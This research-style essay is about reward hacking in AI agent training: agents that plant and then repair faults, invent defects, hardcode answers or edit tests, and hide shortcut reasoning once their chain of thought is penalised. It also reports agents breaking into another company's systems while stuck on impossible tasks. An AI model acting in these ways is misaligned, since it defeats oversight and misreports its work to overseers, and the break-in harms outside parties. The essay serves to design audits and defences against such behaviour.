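In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (2013), Mimra, Rasch and Waibel tested whether a seller's record keeps it honest. They used the same costs and values as Dulleck and colleagues. Sellers had no liability, and customers could not verify the treatment. In the main experiment, 256 people played in markets of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. Some customers could see only their own history with each seller, while others could see everyone's, as on a review website. Sellers set their own prices in half of the markets, and the researchers fixed prices at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds in the other half.

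| Prices | History that customers could see | Undertreatment, rounds 1–9 | Overcharging, rounds 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Their own | 31% | 71% |
| Fixed | Everyone's | 24% | 41% |
| Set by sellers | Their own | 58% | 78% |
| Set by sellers | Everyone's | 63% | 87% |

Reputation reduced undertreatment only when prices were fixed. When sellers could set their own prices, a seller who had cheated could win customers back with a discount. The average price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.30 before a seller's first undertreatment to 6.04 afterwards. This barely covered the cost of 6, so sellers had little reason to provide that treatment.

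Public reviews had less effect than one might expect. The differences in undertreatment between private and public histories could be due to chance. Under fixed prices, overcharging was lower with public histories, but this advantage disappeared in a further experiment with lower prices of 3 and 7. A good reputation seems worth protecting only if honest work is profitable enough.

Sellers also stopped protecting their reputations near the end. In rounds 10 to 16, undertreatment in the fixed-price markets rose to 87%, partly because the price of the expensive treatment dropped to 3 and sellers lost money by providing it. But undertreatment had already risen in round nine, when the price was still 8. It averaged 23% over the first eight rounds and 28% over the first nine, which implies a rate of roughly 65% in round nine. Sellers knew that the price was about to fall, so a good record was no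 longer worth much to them.

### Why an agent in training has no reputation

A mechanic who cheats a customer risks losing later work, but an agent in ordinary training faces no such risk. The algorithm gives it the next task regardless of what it did in the last one, and each episode's reward depends only on that episode. Even a perfect public record of the agent's faults would make no difference unless it affected the agent's reward.

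An outer loop that selects among versions of an agent can create something like a reputation. If a developer records how many new faults each version introduces and keeps only the versions with the fewest, a version that tends to break things is less likely to be kept. The developer would have to count every fault a version caused, including those it later fixed, because a record of completed repairs would have the same flaw as the earlier ranking by closed tickets.

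Such a reputation needn't collapse near the end as it did among the students, who knew which round they were in and could change their behaviour. A model could do the same only if its input indicated how long it had left, for example through a notice that the company will replace it next week.

### An audit with known faults

A developer can use the method of the audit studies to count the faults an agent causes. The developer starts the agent in a codebase with known faults, saves a copy of the codebase after every edit the agent submits as finished, and runs a hidden set of tests on each copy.

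Suppose the starting code has two known faults, the agent submits three edits, and it reports that it has repaired invoices, login and search. The audit finds:

| Feature | Start | After edit 1 | After edit 2 | After edit 3 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Known fault, repaired by edit 2 |
| Dates | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Known fault, missed |
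| Login | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | New fault from edit 1, repaired by edit 3 |
| Currency | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | New fault from edit 2, not repaired |
| Search | Works | Works | Works | Works | Invented defect |

If each reported repair earns 1, the agent receives 3 for one useful repair. Comparing the start with the end would reveal the currency fault but not the login fault, because the agent had already repaired the login fault. This comparison is likely to miss a manufactured defect, because the agent will probably have repaired it by the end.

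Checking every copy takes more work. If a fault is still present after 64 edits, the developer can find the responsible edit in six tests by testing the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A fault that was introduced and later removed could be in any of the copies, so the developer may have to test all 64. The developer should leave out unfinished edits, since programmers often break code temporarily while reorganising it.

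The audit shows which edit caused the login fault, but not whether the reward for repairs contributed to the fault. To find out, the developer could run the same audit on a version of the agent trained without rewards for repair, and see whether that version introduces as many faults.

### How often to audit

A developer may not be able to afford a full audit of every episode. Suppose breaking something and fixing it earns g more than getting it right the first time. The developer audits a share a of episodes, and an audit finds the fault with probability d. An agent that is caught loses the extra reward and pays a penalty P. Breaking things then lowers the expected reward when

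**a > g / [d · (g + P)]**

| Penalty | Share to audit if audits find every fault | Share to audit if audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 40% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 2% |

A penalty of 0.9 and an audit of one episode in ten would be just enough to cancel the gain from a bonus of 0.1, like the one that made the chart model's first drafts worse.

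Audits can also blame an agent that did nothing wrong. If this happens with probability f, honest work also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes

a > g / [d · (g + P) − f · P]

If the penalty is nine times the gain and audits find half of the faults, a 10% false-blame rate raises the share that must be audited from 20% to about 24%. If audits blame innocent agents as often as guilty ones, no amount of auditing is enough. False blame also gives the agent more reason to change nothing.

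With GRPO, a developer can't save money by auditing rarely and setting an enormous penalty, although these sums suggest otherwise. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of the scores, which a larger penalty also increases. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a task are right the first time and score 1, while the other breaks something, fixes it and scores 1.1. Without an audit, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If an audit catches it and the penalty takes its score below 1, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. The audits therefore have to catch such an attempt more than half of the time to discourage the behavior. When four of the eight attempts break and fix things, the audits still have to catch about a quarter of them, however large the penalty.

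The developer could avoid this by not dividing by the spread. Another option is to give the repair bonus only in episodes that have passed an audit. Breaking and fixing things would then bring no extra reward in unaudited episodes, however few episodes the developer audits. But the agent would also get less encouragement to learn to repair.

### When the checks are limited or wrong

An audit costs more than an ordinary automatic check, but a developer can't count on finding the problem in the training records instead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. A checker might give the same verdicts in a case where every accepted answer is right and in one where some are wrong. Training then produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both cases, so no method that looks only at those records can tell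 them apart. The developer needs some other information about which answers are right.

They then tested how much auditing it takes to provide that information. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. In some runs, an audit checked a random share of the accepted answers and revealed whether each was fully correct.

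| Training | Accepted by the checker | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and cut the audits per run from about 293 to 72. The method estimated which change to the model would make the discovered errors less likely, and added that change to GRPO's update instead of subtracting a penalty from the score. Dividing by the spread of the scores therefore couldn't shrink the effect of an audit.

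The result is encouraging, but these audits were much better than most code audits are likely to be. They were always correct, and every accepted answer had a chance of being chosen for audit. If an audit never tests how a program handles two users at once, the agent has no reason to avoid that kind of fault, however often the developer runs the audit. Moya and colleagues list inaccurate audits as a limitation but didn't test them. Random mistakes by the auditor would probably do less harm than consistent ones, because the agent could learn to exploit a mistake that the auditor always makes.

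### Paying agents to report defects

It would take less work if agents reported faults themselves. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight AI models programming problems with faulty tests that could reject a valid solution. The models could cheat by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. In some conditions they also had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

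| Condition | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the share of problems solved didn't fall. The reports were accurate 99.4% of the time. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither, so either one alone may not work for every model.

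Gomez didn't train the models or reward them for reporting, so the high accuracy may not last if models are rewarded for it. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. It made the proposal after agents in a cybersecurity test were given tasks that were impossible as configured and broke into another company's systems while looking for a way around them.

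Such a reward could encourage the agent to invent defects. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each report the grader accepts, and the grader accepts 10% of false reports, then the agent gains 0.1 on average from a false report. A penalty of just over 0.11 for each rejected report would remove that gain. Rosu and Wang dealt with a similar problem by including targets that had nothing wrong with them.

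Checking that a reported fault is real doesn't help against an agent that breaks a test and then reports it. The report would be accurate, and the agent would be guaranteed a reward on a task it might otherwise fail. The agents in Gomez's study could have done this, since 35 of the 85 cases of cheating without the tool or the policy involved changing the test files. Before rewarding a report, the developer should check that the fault also exists in the starting copy.

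### Penalising what the model writes

If a developer penalises a model for writing in its reasoning that it will leave a bug for later, the model may stop writing about the plan but continue to carry it out.

Farquhar makes a general version of this point in *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the MONA experiments. A model that is rewarded for doing a task and penalized for what it writes along the way can learn to hide its reasoning. The loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide the information.

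Google reported more direct evidence in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have looked like success, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

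For manufactured defects, such a penalty could remove the clearest sign that a fault was deliberate. A developer could also apply it by accident. If suspicious reasoning triggers an audit that leads to a penalty, a model that plants faults still earns more by leaving them out of its reasoning. It is safer to randomly choose which episodes to audit for penalties, and to read the reasoning separately for signs of faults the audits missed.
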